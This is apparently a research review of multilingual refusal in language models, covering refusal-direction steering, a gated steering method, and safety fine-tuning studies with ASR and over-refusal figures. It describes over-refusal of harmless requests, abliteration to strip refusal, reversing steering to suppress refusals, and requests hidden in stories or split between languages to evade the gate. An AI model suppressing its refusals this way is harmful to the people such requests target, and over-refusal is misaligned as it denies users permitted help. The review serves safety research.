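Faruna's Arabic result is doubtful. Unsteered Qwen2.5-7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic prompts in that experiment, while Aziz and colleagues measured 82.5% for the same model on different prompts. The difference in prompts could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. Faruna also generated replies with a repetition penalty of 2.5, which makes the model much less likely to reuse a token that has already appeared. Common settings are between 1 and about 1.3, and a penalty this strong can easily garble text, especially in languages whose words the model splits into many tokens. If that happened here,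 some replies may have been too garbled to recognise as refusals.

The choice of layer is the other problem. Faruna describes the clamp as acting on layer 12, but the Qwen results come from layer 26 of 28. Aziz and colleagues found that refusals in Qwen depended most on the direction at layer 15, and the results on Sarvam-30B suggest that activations become more language-specific near the output. A direction from such a late layer is less likely to represent the same thing in Arabic as in English. Using a late layer may also be why Qwen needed such a high α.

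Faruna's geometric measure does not explain the failure in Arabic either. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the average activation of harmful prompts in English and in the other language. Neither average has a harmless average subtracted from it, so the measure reflects any difference between the languages. Arabic has a distance of 0.90 and Yoruba 0.95, so if distance explained the failure, steering should have failed in Yoruba too. Faruna's results for Arabic are also inconsistent, since the table for Llama-3-8B lists a gain of 21 points under the original clamp, while the text describes the effect as negative at every strength. Until someone repeats the experiment with ordinary generation settings and a middle layer, the result of Wang and colleagues is the better guide to Arabic.

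### A gate trained on well-resourced languages

Aziz and colleagues keep the simple addition but put a classifier in front of it, which they call a few-shot latent gate. To build it, they compute one refusal direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, at the layer they had chosen for the pooled direction. They then apply singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the few perpendicular axes that best capture a set of vectors, and keep ten axes. Because there are only ten source directions, these axes capture them completely. Using the axes reduces each request from thousands of coordinates to ten.

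The gate is a logistic regression on those coordinates z₁ to z₁₀:

g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀ + c

Training sets the weights w and the constant c so that g is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The training examples are 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each high-resource language, plus, in the main version, 32 of each in the target language. The researchers then pick the threshold τ that gives the best F1 score on the training examples. While the model runs, the steering depends on which side of τ a request falls:

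if g > τ: x′ = x + λ r̂

otherwise: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

The strength λ is also computed from the high-resource languages, as the upper quartile of the harmful requests' scores minus the lower quartile of the harmless requests' scores. For example, if a quarter of the harmful requests score above 7 and a quarter of the harmless ones score below 1, λ is 6. Adding 6 to the score of a low-resource harmful request that starts at 4 raises it to 10, well above the usual range. Steering every request this strongly would be risky, but the gate is meant to exclude the harmless ones.

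Ten axes worked only slightly better than one, raising the F1 score from 0.776 to 0.810 when averaged over different numbers of target-language examples. On two test sets of harmful requests not used to train the gate, Qwen and Gemma did best with the single pooled direction and one example of each kind to set its threshold. Llama did better with ten axes, which raised balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) from 0.653 to 0.765 on MultiJail, which was translated by native speakers, and from 0.560 to 0.713 on IndoSafety.

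Examples from one low-resource language can also work for another, depending on the model. In Gemma, a gate calibrated on one low-resource language had an average F1 of 0.908 on the other five and 0.912 on its own. The figures were 0.792 and 0.843 in Qwen, and 0.628 and 0.804 in Llama. Aziz and colleagues found no consistent link between transfer and language family or script. A developer with examples in Swahili but not Khmer could therefore reuse the Swahili gate for Khmer in Gemma, but probably should not in Llama.

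### The comparison with CAST and AdaSteer

Aziz and colleagues compared their gate with two existing methods. CAST also makes a yes-or-no decision for each request, steering when the cosine similarity between the request's activation and a condition vector crosses a threshold. AdaSteer instead uses two directions, one for rejection and one for harmfulness, and calculates from each request's activation how much of each to apply.

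The table gives the average refusal selectivity in the six low-resource languages, in points. "Own data" means the examples or vectors that the makers of each method released, and "matched data" means the same examples that the main version of the gate received, including 32 of each kind from the target language:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
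| No steering | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| Gate, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Gate, matched data | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST, own data | 19.2 | 62.9 | 10.5 | 30.9 |
| CAST, matched data | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, own data | 12.0 | 48.0 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| AdaSteer, matched data | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

The gate with matched data had the highest selectivity in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language. The exception was Qwen in Yoruba, where the version without Yoruba examples scored 0.6 points higher. On average, the gate with matched data raised refusals of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2% and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%.

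CAST did no better than no steering, and AdaSteer did worse. But AdaSteer's score of 6.8 probably exaggerates the gate's lead over it. Aziz and colleagues rebuilt AdaSteer from their data, and their version was much weaker than the original, which scored 29.4 with its released vectors. In Gemma, the rebuilt version refused 72.4% of harmless Amharic requests, compared with 29.6% for the original. People who propose a method rarely tune its competitors as carefully as their own, and that seems to have happened here. The gate's 20-point gain over the unsteered models isn't affected by how competitors were tuned.

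The average also covers large differences between languages. The table gives the refusal rates before and after the gate with matched data, in percent, with harmful requests first and harmless ones in brackets:

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swahili | 23 → 57 (9 → 10) | 86 → 97 (1 → 4) | 39 → 54 (1 → 1) |
| Amharic | 4 → 32 (5 → 10) | 73 → 92 (14 → 16) | 10 → 32 (7 → 8) |
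| Burmese | 30 → 51 (8 → 11) | 55 → 85 (4 → 6) | 40 → 47 (8 → 7) |
| Khmer | 31 → 74 (7 → 16) | 74 → 91 (5 → 8) | 45 → 58 (5 → 5) |
| Sinhala | 41 → 75 (12 → 26) | 67 → 90 (6 → 8) | 41 → 64 (5 → 8) |
| Yoruba | 44 → 87 (40 → 49) | 67 → 90 (30 → 26) | 21 → 33 (10 → 9) |

Gemma with the gate refuses harmful requests in these languages about as often as it does in high-resource languages without steering. Its refusal rates still stand out only for Burmese and for harmless requests in Yoruba. Qwen improves, but it now refuses a quarter of harmless requests in Sinhala and half in Yoruba. Llama's refusal rate stays far below the 83.5% it reaches in high-resource languages in every case.

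Llama is also the model that needs the target-language examples. With only high-resource data, its gate lowered selectivity from 26.6 points to 19.0. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 44.8% to 25.3% in Khmer and from 38.6% to 29.0% in Swahili. This can happen because the gate removes the direction from every request it classifies as harmless. When it misclassifies a harmful request that the unsteered model would have refused, the removal suppresses that refusal. A gate that left requests classified as harmless unchanged would avoid this problem, but it could not reduce over-refusal, which the removal seems to have done for Gemma in Yoruba. Adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language moved Llama's threshold enough to raise selectivity 15 points above that of the unsteered model.

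### Requests the gated models still do not refuse

Nearly all the harmful requests that the gated Gemma still fails to refuse are ones the gate missed, while Qwen and Llama also fail to refuse many that the gate caught, despite steering. The share of remaining failures due to gate misses also varies by language. In Qwen, it was 89% in Burmese but only 29% in Swahili and 23% in Amharic. In Llama, it ranged from 61% in Swahili to 26% in Yoruba. More Burmese examples for the gate would therefore probably help Qwen, while more Swahili examples would do little, because the gate already catches most harmful Swahili requests and most of the remaining failures happen despite steering.

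Lowering the gate's threshold would catch more of the missed harmful requests, but it would also make the model wrongly refuse more harmless ones. On average, the harmful requests that stayed unrefused lay closer to the threshold than those that steering corrected, and the harmless requests that the model newly refused under steering lay closer to it than those it kept answering.

When Aziz and colleagues steered every harmful request in IndoSafety without a gate, Qwen refused 71.5%, Gemma 92.7% and Llama 62.4%. With the gate, the rates were 68.1%, 88.7% and 60.4%. A gate that caught every harmful request would therefore have raised refusal by only 2 to 4 points on this dataset. The rest of the shortfall in Qwen and Llama comes from the steering itself or from the quality of the replies.

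Low-resource languages need stronger steering to reach their peak refusal rate, but increasing a vector's strength can also change what it steers towards. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated one. Hewitt constructed these vectors on purpose, so they don't show that refusal directions behave this way. Because the effect is possible, though, researchers have to retest a strength that works in English when they use it in Amharic, and read the replies as well as count the refusals.

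### Where the evidence stops

The harmless requests in the gate's tests were all ordinary instructions. Harmless requests with alarming wording would probably mislead the gate too, even though it learns from ten languages and some target-language examples, while Balani and Panda's classifier was trained on English. Aziz and colleagues found a related weakness on IndoSafety, where the classifier did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and over-reliance on chatbots. Those requests are less obviously harmful in their wording than requests about weapons.

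The evidence that the gate leaves general ability intact is weak. On a multilingual version of MMLU, accuracy in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba changed by an average of 0.6 points or less in each model. But Qwen and Gemma scored between 23% and 30% in these languages with or without steering, and guessing on the four-option questions gives 25%, so they had little accuracy to lose. Llama scored somewhat higher, with 34.5% in Swahili, and steering did not lower its score. The gate added only 0.7% to 2.2% to the time needed to generate a reply, compared with 3.4% to 13.6% for CAST and 8.7% to 10.1% for AdaSteer.

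Neither study reports how often the steered replies were in the language of the request. Faruna describes Llama-3.1-70B's refusals as appropriate to the language. Aziz and colleagues use a judge that accepts a clear refusal in any language, and they warn that the gate doesn't guarantee the wording of a refusal.

All these methods need access to the activations, so only a model's developer or someone who hosts an open model can use them. Anyone with that access could just as easily reverse the steering to suppress refusals, a risk that Faruna acknowledges.

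The models are also mostly small and no longer new. Aziz and colleagues tested three with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and warn that larger models, or models that send each token through only part of the network, may work differently. Faruna's study includes one 70-billion-parameter model, but it is the only model for which the study doesn't count refusals of harmless requests. Some newer models, such as Qwen3.5-27B, leave little room for improvement. Olmo-3.1-32B refuses much less reliably in translation, so it would be more useful for testing the gate.

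Both studies mostly used direct requests for something harmful, and Faruna left out jailbreaks. Aziz and colleagues do not claim that the gate withstands prompts written to get around it. A harmful request hidden in a story or split between two languages could score low enough that the gate removes the refusal direction, making the model less likely to refuse than without steering.

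## Safety fine-tuning on English alone and on many languages

A developer who fine-tunes a model to refuse has to choose the languages of the training examples. English examples are cheap and plentiful, and the evidence for a refusal direction shared across languages suggests that training on them could strengthen refusal in other languages too. The size of this effect depends on the model's size and the amount of data, and small models may stop replying in the user's language.

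### Results from 2024

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, started from Llama-2-7B before any chat training. They translated a public English dataset of human preferences between replies into nine other languages and trained the model on all ten languages at once, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Five of the languages were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian) and five, including English, were high-resource. The researchers also tested Llama-2-Chat, Meta's safety-trained version.

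They sorted replies to harmful requests into harmful, harmless and irrelevant ones. The following rate is the share of replies that are relevant, and the harmful rate is the share of those relevant replies that are harmful. Both are in percent:

| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
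| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| After SFT | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| After SFT and RLHF | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

SFT lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20 points in high-resource languages but by only about 10 in low-resource ones, even though it used the same data translated into every language. RLHF then undid part of the gain. When SFT used one language at a time, data in a high-resource language helped only high-resource languages, and data in a low-resource language helped neither group. The researchers traced the weaker results in low-resource languages to pretraining, where the model had seen too little text in those languages to benefit from safety examples in them.

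The harmful rate overstates the danger because it counts only relevant replies. Llama-2-Chat gave relevant replies to only 37% of the requests in low-resource languages, and 57% of those replies were harmful, so about 21% of all the requests got a harmful answer. The same calculation gives about 32% in the high-resource languages. The researchers also used a translation model with only 1.3 billion parameters, so some of the training text in languages like Kamba may have been poor.

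Safety training against toxic text transferred much better. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train models to prefer the non-toxic of two continuations for each of 24,576 English prompts. They then tested the models on toxic prompts in 17 languages, generating 25 continuations per prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama-3-8B. The researchers attribute the smaller relative drop in larger models to their training method, which adjusted less than 2% of the parameters. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

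Li and colleagues found that English DPO reduced toxicity in other languages because it made neurons shared across languages less active. These neurons are in the small networks that process each token separately. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the activation by adding a fixed vector to the activation. The vectors from the shared neurons make toxic words more likely in several languages at once, and toxic prompts in different languages activated the same neurons. Transfer was strongest to languages whose sentences the model represents much like their English translations.

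This does not show that refusal also transfers. A model can become less toxic by avoiding certain words, but to refuse a request it has to recognise what the user wants. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which English training gave limited protection against malicious instructions. They could also test only languages that their toxicity classifier supports, which leaves out most low-resource ones.

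Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, trained a model on several languages directly. Native speakers wrote about 900 harmful prompts in each of eight languages and marked each harm as global or local. One local example presumes that the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not be educated. The researchers took 100 of these prompts in each of six languages (English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic), had a language model write variations, and trained the multilingual model Aya 23 8B on a mixture in which 15% of the examples concerned safety.

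SFT cut the share of harmful replies to translated prompts by 56.6%, and SFT followed by DPO cut it by 54.7%. On prompts written by native speakers, the two-stage training cut harmful replies by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but only 32.1% in French. The safety training didn't make the model worse at general tasks. A judge preferred the safety-trained model's replies to the original model's in 71% of comparisons on 200 ordinary requests, although these comparisons didn't test whether it refuses harmless requests that sound alarming.

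Training on local harms alone worked better than training on global harms or on both. After SFT and DPO on local harms, the model gave harmful replies to 7.6% of local and 8.0% of global prompts, compared with 10.6% and 12.9% after training on both.

GPT-4 judged the replies behind these percentages, and human annotators were much stricter. In a sample, the annotators rated 56.7% of the original model's replies and 30.5% of the trained model's replies as harmful, while GPT-4 rated 30.8% and 14.4% as harmful. Training therefore did reduce harmful replies, but about twice as many remain as the main results suggest. All six languages are high- or medium-resource by the Common Crawl measure, so the study doesn't contradict what Shen and colleagues found for Hausa and Igbo.

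### Twelve European languages and four data mixes

In July 2026 Krasnodębska and colleagues published RefusEU, a dataset of refusals in 12 European languages. Mistral-Small-24B wrote harmful questions covering 14 categories of harm. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the refusals, and an abliterated copy of it wrote the harmful answers. A reviewer checked English translations of 100 examples per language and found that every preferred reply was a safe refusal. The rejected replies were less consistent, with only 57 of the 100 dangerous in German and only 63 in both French and Latvian.

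The researchers then ran DPO on abliterated copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, so that Meta's own safety training would not mask the effect of the new data. They compared four mixes: all 12 languages in equal amounts, the six high-resource languages, English alone, and every language except English. The high-resource group consists of English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the low-resource group of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The table gives the average ASR in percent on 1,400 held-out requests per language:

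| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original chat model | | 2.02 | 18.49 | 1.61 | 4.42 |
| Refusal removed, no retraining | | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| High-resource only | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
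| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |

In the 70B model, training on all 12 languages worked best in both groups. English-only training left an ASR of 9.06% in the low-resource languages, about twice that of the original chat model. Most of the failures were in Slovenian (19.8% ASR) and Slovak (13.5%), while Polish had an ASR of 2.1%.

With the 8B model, by contrast, English-only training gave a lower ASR in the low-resource languages than training on all 12. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced data gave the lowest ASR at both sizes, but in their 8B results it had the highest average ASR of the four mixes, at 3.5% over all languages compared with 2.1% to 3.2% for the others. These gaps are small, and a second training run might reorder the mixes.

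The 70B comparison doesn't show that the languages made the difference, because the balanced mix has 12 times as many pairs as the English one (34,668 against 2,889). With the same number of passes over the data, the model also trained for 12 times as many steps. The high-resource mix contains no Slavic or Baltic text, yet it lowered the low-resource ASR from 9.06% to 5.18%, so some of the benefit must come from extra data or from variety in general. A run on 2,889 pairs spread evenly over the 12 languages would separate the effects, but the researchers did not include one.

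Starting from an abliterated model also limits the conclusions. Abliteration removes the refusal direction but leaves the rest of Meta's safety training in place, so DPO may have restored the model's use of knowledge it already had. That is probably easier than teaching refusal to a model that never had safety training, as Shen and colleagues tried to do.

### Refusals in the wrong language

The 8B model's low ASRs don't reflect a change in the language of its replies. The original chat model nearly always answered in the language of the request. The abliterated copy did so in 84% of cases in the six low-resource languages, and English-only training lowered this to 49%, with only 23% in Slovak. (The 84% and 49% are averages of the figures for each language and differ slightly from the printed average.) Krasnodębska and colleagues don't say which language the other replies were in, though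 English is the most likely.

Training on all 12 languages kept 70% of replies to requests in low-resource languages in the right language, but it did worse on French. The 8B model answered French requests in French 22% of the time after balanced training, compared with 95% after English-only training. The 70B model almost always replied in the user's language under every training mix, except for Italian with balanced data, where it did so 86% of the time.

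Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the abliterated 8B model on each language by itself. Every run used 2,889 pairs, so these comparisons avoid the problem of unequal amounts. Together they form a 12-by-12 table of ASRs. Part of it appears below, with the training language in the rows and the test language in the columns:

| Trained on | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Polish | Czech | Slovak | Latvian |
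| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Spanish | 6.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 23.8 |
| Portuguese | 5.3 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 23.7 | 26.1 |
| Polish | 12.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 19.6 |
| Czech | 10.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 18.8 |
| Slovak | 17.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 26.1 | 22.1 | 33.0 | 23.9 | 18.4 | 8.1 |

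English was the most useful training language. In seven of the other 11 languages, training on English data gave a lower ASR than training on data in the language itself. Latvian was the least useful, and after training on it the model still answered 35% of harmful English requests.

Relatedness between languages seems to help refusal transfer somewhat, but the choice of training language matters more. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that refusal transfers better between related languages, and some of their results support this. Training on Spanish or Portuguese lowered ASR in the other to about 2%, and training on Slovak helped Czech much more than Polish. But training on French lowered ASR in Portuguese (to 0.8%) and Czech (to 1.9%) more than training on their closer relatives did. Training on Latvian left an ASR of 18.0% in Lithuanian, the other Baltic language, which was higher than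 in German.

Much of the difference between training languages seems to come from replies in the wrong language. The next table averages over the six low-resource languages, for the runs that trained on a high-resource one:

| Trained on | ASR (%) | Replies in the language of the request (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 3.3 | 49 |
| French | 3.5 | 16 |
| German | 7.7 | 13 |
| Spanish | 11.8 | 44 |
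| Italian | 14.5 | 83 |
| Portuguese | 16.9 | 77 |

The two models that replied most often in the user's language, trained on Italian and Portuguese, also answered harmful requests most often. A small model may refuse more readily in a language it has been trained to refuse in, so fine-tuning that makes it stop replying in Slovak or Latvian may lead to more refusals. Six runs are too few to establish this, and the Latvian run breaks the pattern, with an ASR of 20.9% and only 32% of replies in the right language.

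An existing model shows the same combination of safe replies in the wrong language. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave their test to seven chat models that they had not retrained. The averages below come from the figures for each language, in percent:

| Model | ASR, high-resource | ASR, low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.5 | 5.3 |
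| Mistral-Small-24B | 6.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.7 | 16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.7 | 35.3 |

The two Llama models' scores differ slightly from those above because the study lists two sets of results for them. GPT-OSS-20B was the safest model, but it almost always refused with the same short English sentence. It replied in the user's language to only 14% of low-resource requests and to fewer than 8% of requests in each high-resource language other than English.

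### What training on refusals alone can cost

DPO on RefusEU changed scores on a multilingual version of MMLU by less than 0.6 points in nearly every language, and Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that multilingual safety training need not harm general performance. They also gave the models 50 ordinary tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text or writing a polite request, and a judge scored the replies from 1 to 5 for fluency and for correctness, meaning whether they did what the task asked. In the six low-resource languages, however, the 8B model's correctness fell from 2.05 after abliteration to 1.71 with balanced data and 1.14 with English only. The 70B model's correctness fell from 4.15 to 3.31 with balanced data, although its fluency rose from 4.01 to 4.46.

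A model that politely declines ordinary tasks would produce this combination of fluent but unhelpful replies. The preferred reply in RefusEU is always a refusal, so the model cannot learn from this data when to answer. Zbib and colleagues found that refusal-only training made models refuse most harmless Arabic prompts. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so this explanation is untested. Over-refusal could also explain a result from Neuwinger and colleagues, who ran a public model trained on RefusEU through MultiJail, which includes Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The model had an ASR of 0.0% over the nine languages other than English, eight of which are absent from RefusEU.

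For small models, Krasnodębska and colleagues also tried using a separate model, EuroLLM-9B, to translate the task into English and the answer back. In the low-resource languages, this raised fluency and correctness for the 8B models, including the original chat model, but made little difference to the 70B models. In principle, translating harmful requests into English would also let a model refuse in the language it handles best, but the researchers tested translation only on ordinary tasks and report no ASRs for it.

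### Training with harmless counterparts

Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on refusals and on helpful answers to closely matched harmless requests, to teach them when not to refuse. They built the data by using templates to expand 2,000 English prompts into 44 languages, and held out the HarmBench requests for testing. In the SFT stage, refusals made up 10.5% of the training signal, answers to harmless requests 16%, and general instructions the rest.

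For the DPO stage, the researchers built preference pairs by sampling several replies to each prompt from the fine-tuned model. When a harmful prompt produced both a refusal and a harmful answer, they marked the refusal as preferred. For harmless prompts, they marked a helpful answer as preferred over a refusal. By then the model rarely answered harmful requests, so 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus-8B came from harmless prompts. The DPO stage therefore mainly taught the model to stop refusing harmless requests, whereas DPO on RefusEU taught only refusal.

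The table gives the results for four chat models, in percent. ASR and over-refusal are averages over the languages of the HarmBench test, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

| Model | Stage | ASR | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus-8B | Before | 10.3 | 10.3 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| | SFT | 3.0 | 13.4 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| | SFT and DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
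| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Before | 2.3 | 23.2 | 70.2 | 80.2 |
| | SFT | 3.0 | 13.5 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| | SFT and DPO | 1.3 | 6.0 | 64.0 | 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Before | 21.5 | 2.7 | 67.1 | 83.0 |
| | SFT | 4.3 | 28.4 | 60.6 | 75.6 |
| | SFT and DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 62.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 15.9 | 4.5 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| | SFT | 1.7 | 14.1 | 65.2 | 67.9 |
| | SFT and DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 63.6 | 68.5 |

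SFT produced most of the fall in ASR, except in Apertus-v1.5, which already refused reliably. The ASR was also lower after DPO than in the original models when scored by two judges from another model family. The trained models withstood jailbreak templates much better, with the ASR on harmful requests in such templates falling from 24.6% to 0.5% in Llama and from 31.8% to 0.2% in Apertus-8B.

Over-refusal rose after SFT in three of the four models, most in Olmo. DPO then brought it below its original level in both Apertus models and close to that level in Llama, but in Olmo it remained about seven times its original level. The SFT figures may overstate over-refusal, because many of the "refusals" were partial or hedged answers, and most of the over-refusal disappears if only full refusals are counted.

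Testing Olmo only in English would have missed the rise in over-refusal in Swahili and Estonian. In English, it refused 10.3% of harmless requests before training and 10.1% after both stages. The rate rose from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili and from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian.

Mathematics scores fell by 7 to 16 points, and DPO recovered little of the loss. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data caused it, and one of their other runs supports this explanation. When they trained the version of Apertus-v1.5 with no prior chat training, its GSM8K score fell from 67.6 to 58.0 with the full mixture but only to 66.8 with the safety data alone. If the general data is the cause, a developer with a better instruction set could avoid much of the loss. Llama also lost 8.4 points on MMLU.

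Sixteen of the test languages were not in the training data. On translated requests, their ASR fell from 11.0% to 2.3% in Apertus-8B, from 15.1% to 3.3% in Olmo and from 16.0% to 2.1% in Llama. The final ASR in the trained languages was only 0.1 to 1.2 points lower. Some of the 16 are close to a trained language, as Bosnian is to Croatian, but Basque and Georgian have no close relative among the trained languages and improved about as much in Apertus-8B.

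Safety improved least in some African languages. In Apertus-8B, the ASR fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, although neither language's ASR had looked unusually high before fine-tuning.

In Amharic, which was in the training data, Olmo's ASR rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. As with the larger Olmo model, the starting rate may have been low only because the model could not follow the requests, and practice at answering Amharic instructions could have changed that. If so, training a model to be useful in a language can expose safety failures that were hidden by its poor grasp of the language.

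Neuwinger and colleagues did not train a model on only the English part of their data, so their results can't show how much of the improvement depended on the other languages. The results do show that ordinary SFT and DPO, which contain nothing that forces the model to behave consistently across languages, can extend refusal to many languages missing from the training data. In 2024, Shen and colleagues found much weaker gains in low-resource languages, but they used an older model, a different method and poorer translations, so the difference between the two studies could have several causes.

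### When harmless training weakens refusal in other languages

If safety training in one language can strengthen refusal in others, fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose might weaken it. Developers often adapt a model to a new language by fine-tuning it on ordinary instructions. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects refusal. They wrote 1,000 harmless English instructions with answers and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

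They fine-tuned six small chat models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on one language at a time, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They then sent each model 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, in English and in the fine-tuning language, and measured how often it complied. Native speakers had reviewed the translated requests.

The table gives the compliance rates for the smallest model in each family, in percent, before and after training:

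| Model | Fine-tuned in | English requests | Requests in the fine-tuning language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | |
| | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | |
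| | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

In both Gemma and Llama, training on harmless data in Hindi or Portuguese weakened refusal in English more than the same training in English did. After training, Qwen complied less often with harmful requests, probably because it had become a worse model, since it also complied less often with harmless ones.

A model can look safe in English when fine-tuning has made it unsafe in another language. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In English, the same model generally complied less often after non-English fine-tuning. When models were tested in the language used for fine-tuning, compliance rose more than it did after English fine-tuning in about two-thirds of cases. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent link between these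 changes and the models' general ability.

To find out what had changed inside the models, they compared the harmful-minus-harmless difference for English prompts before and after fine-tuning. English fine-tuning shifted this difference the most in five of the six models, yet it often changed their compliance rate the least. In both Llama models, the smallest shifts went with the largest increases in compliance, but in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small shifts went with more refusals.

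The size of the shift alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has become less safe. The comparison also uses just one set of 44 harmful and 44 harmless prompts, and the harmless prompts differ from the harmful ones in more than harm, like the easy harmless prompts that Balani and Panda criticised.

The size of these effects depends on how strongly the weights added in fine-tuning influence the model. Many of the changes shrank when Hawkins and colleagues reduced this influence to a quarter of the strong setting in their main experiment. In Gemma-3-1B, training in Hindi then raised English compliance to 44.8% instead of 76.8%, while Hindi compliance rose about as much at either setting. Bad translations may also have distorted the Irish results, since reviewers judged 17% of the Irish training examples inaccurate.

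The researchers repeated the English and Hindi runs with the weaker setting on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B again complied with more harmful English requests after harmless training, but English data raised compliance more than Hindi data did. The two larger Qwen models became less compliant. A developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data in one language therefore can't predict the effect on refusal from results on another model, and has to test the new model in both English and the fine-tuning language.

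## Training and weight edits that tie languages together inside the model

Ordinary safety fine-tuning does nothing to make what a model learns in one language carry over to others. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that English data alone was not enough, and good replies in every other language are expensive to collect. Several methods published since 2025 instead use the model's own behaviour in English. They add a term to the training objective, or edit the weights directly, so that an internal quantity in another language, such as Swahili, matches the same quantity in English. If languages share a refusal direction, as Wang and colleagues argue, the model should already contain much of what these methods need.

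### Matching the preference for a safe reply

A model that refuses reliably gives a safe reply a much higher probability than a harmful one. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured this preference with a reward gap. For a request x with a safe reply y₊ and an unsafe reply y₋, it is

RG = log π(y₊ | x) / |y₊| − log π(y₋ | x) / |y₋|

Here π is the model's probability for the whole reply and |y| is the reply's length in tokens. Dividing by length keeps a long harmful reply from seeming improbable just because it is long. If the safe reply has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token and the unsafe one −1.4, the gap is 0.6.

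The researchers translated 100 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public English safety dataset, and compared the average gap with the ASR in each language:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, gap | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, gap | Qwen2.5-7B, ASR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.58 | 9 | 1.87 | 13 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22 | 1.81 | 9 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15 | 0.78 | 20 |
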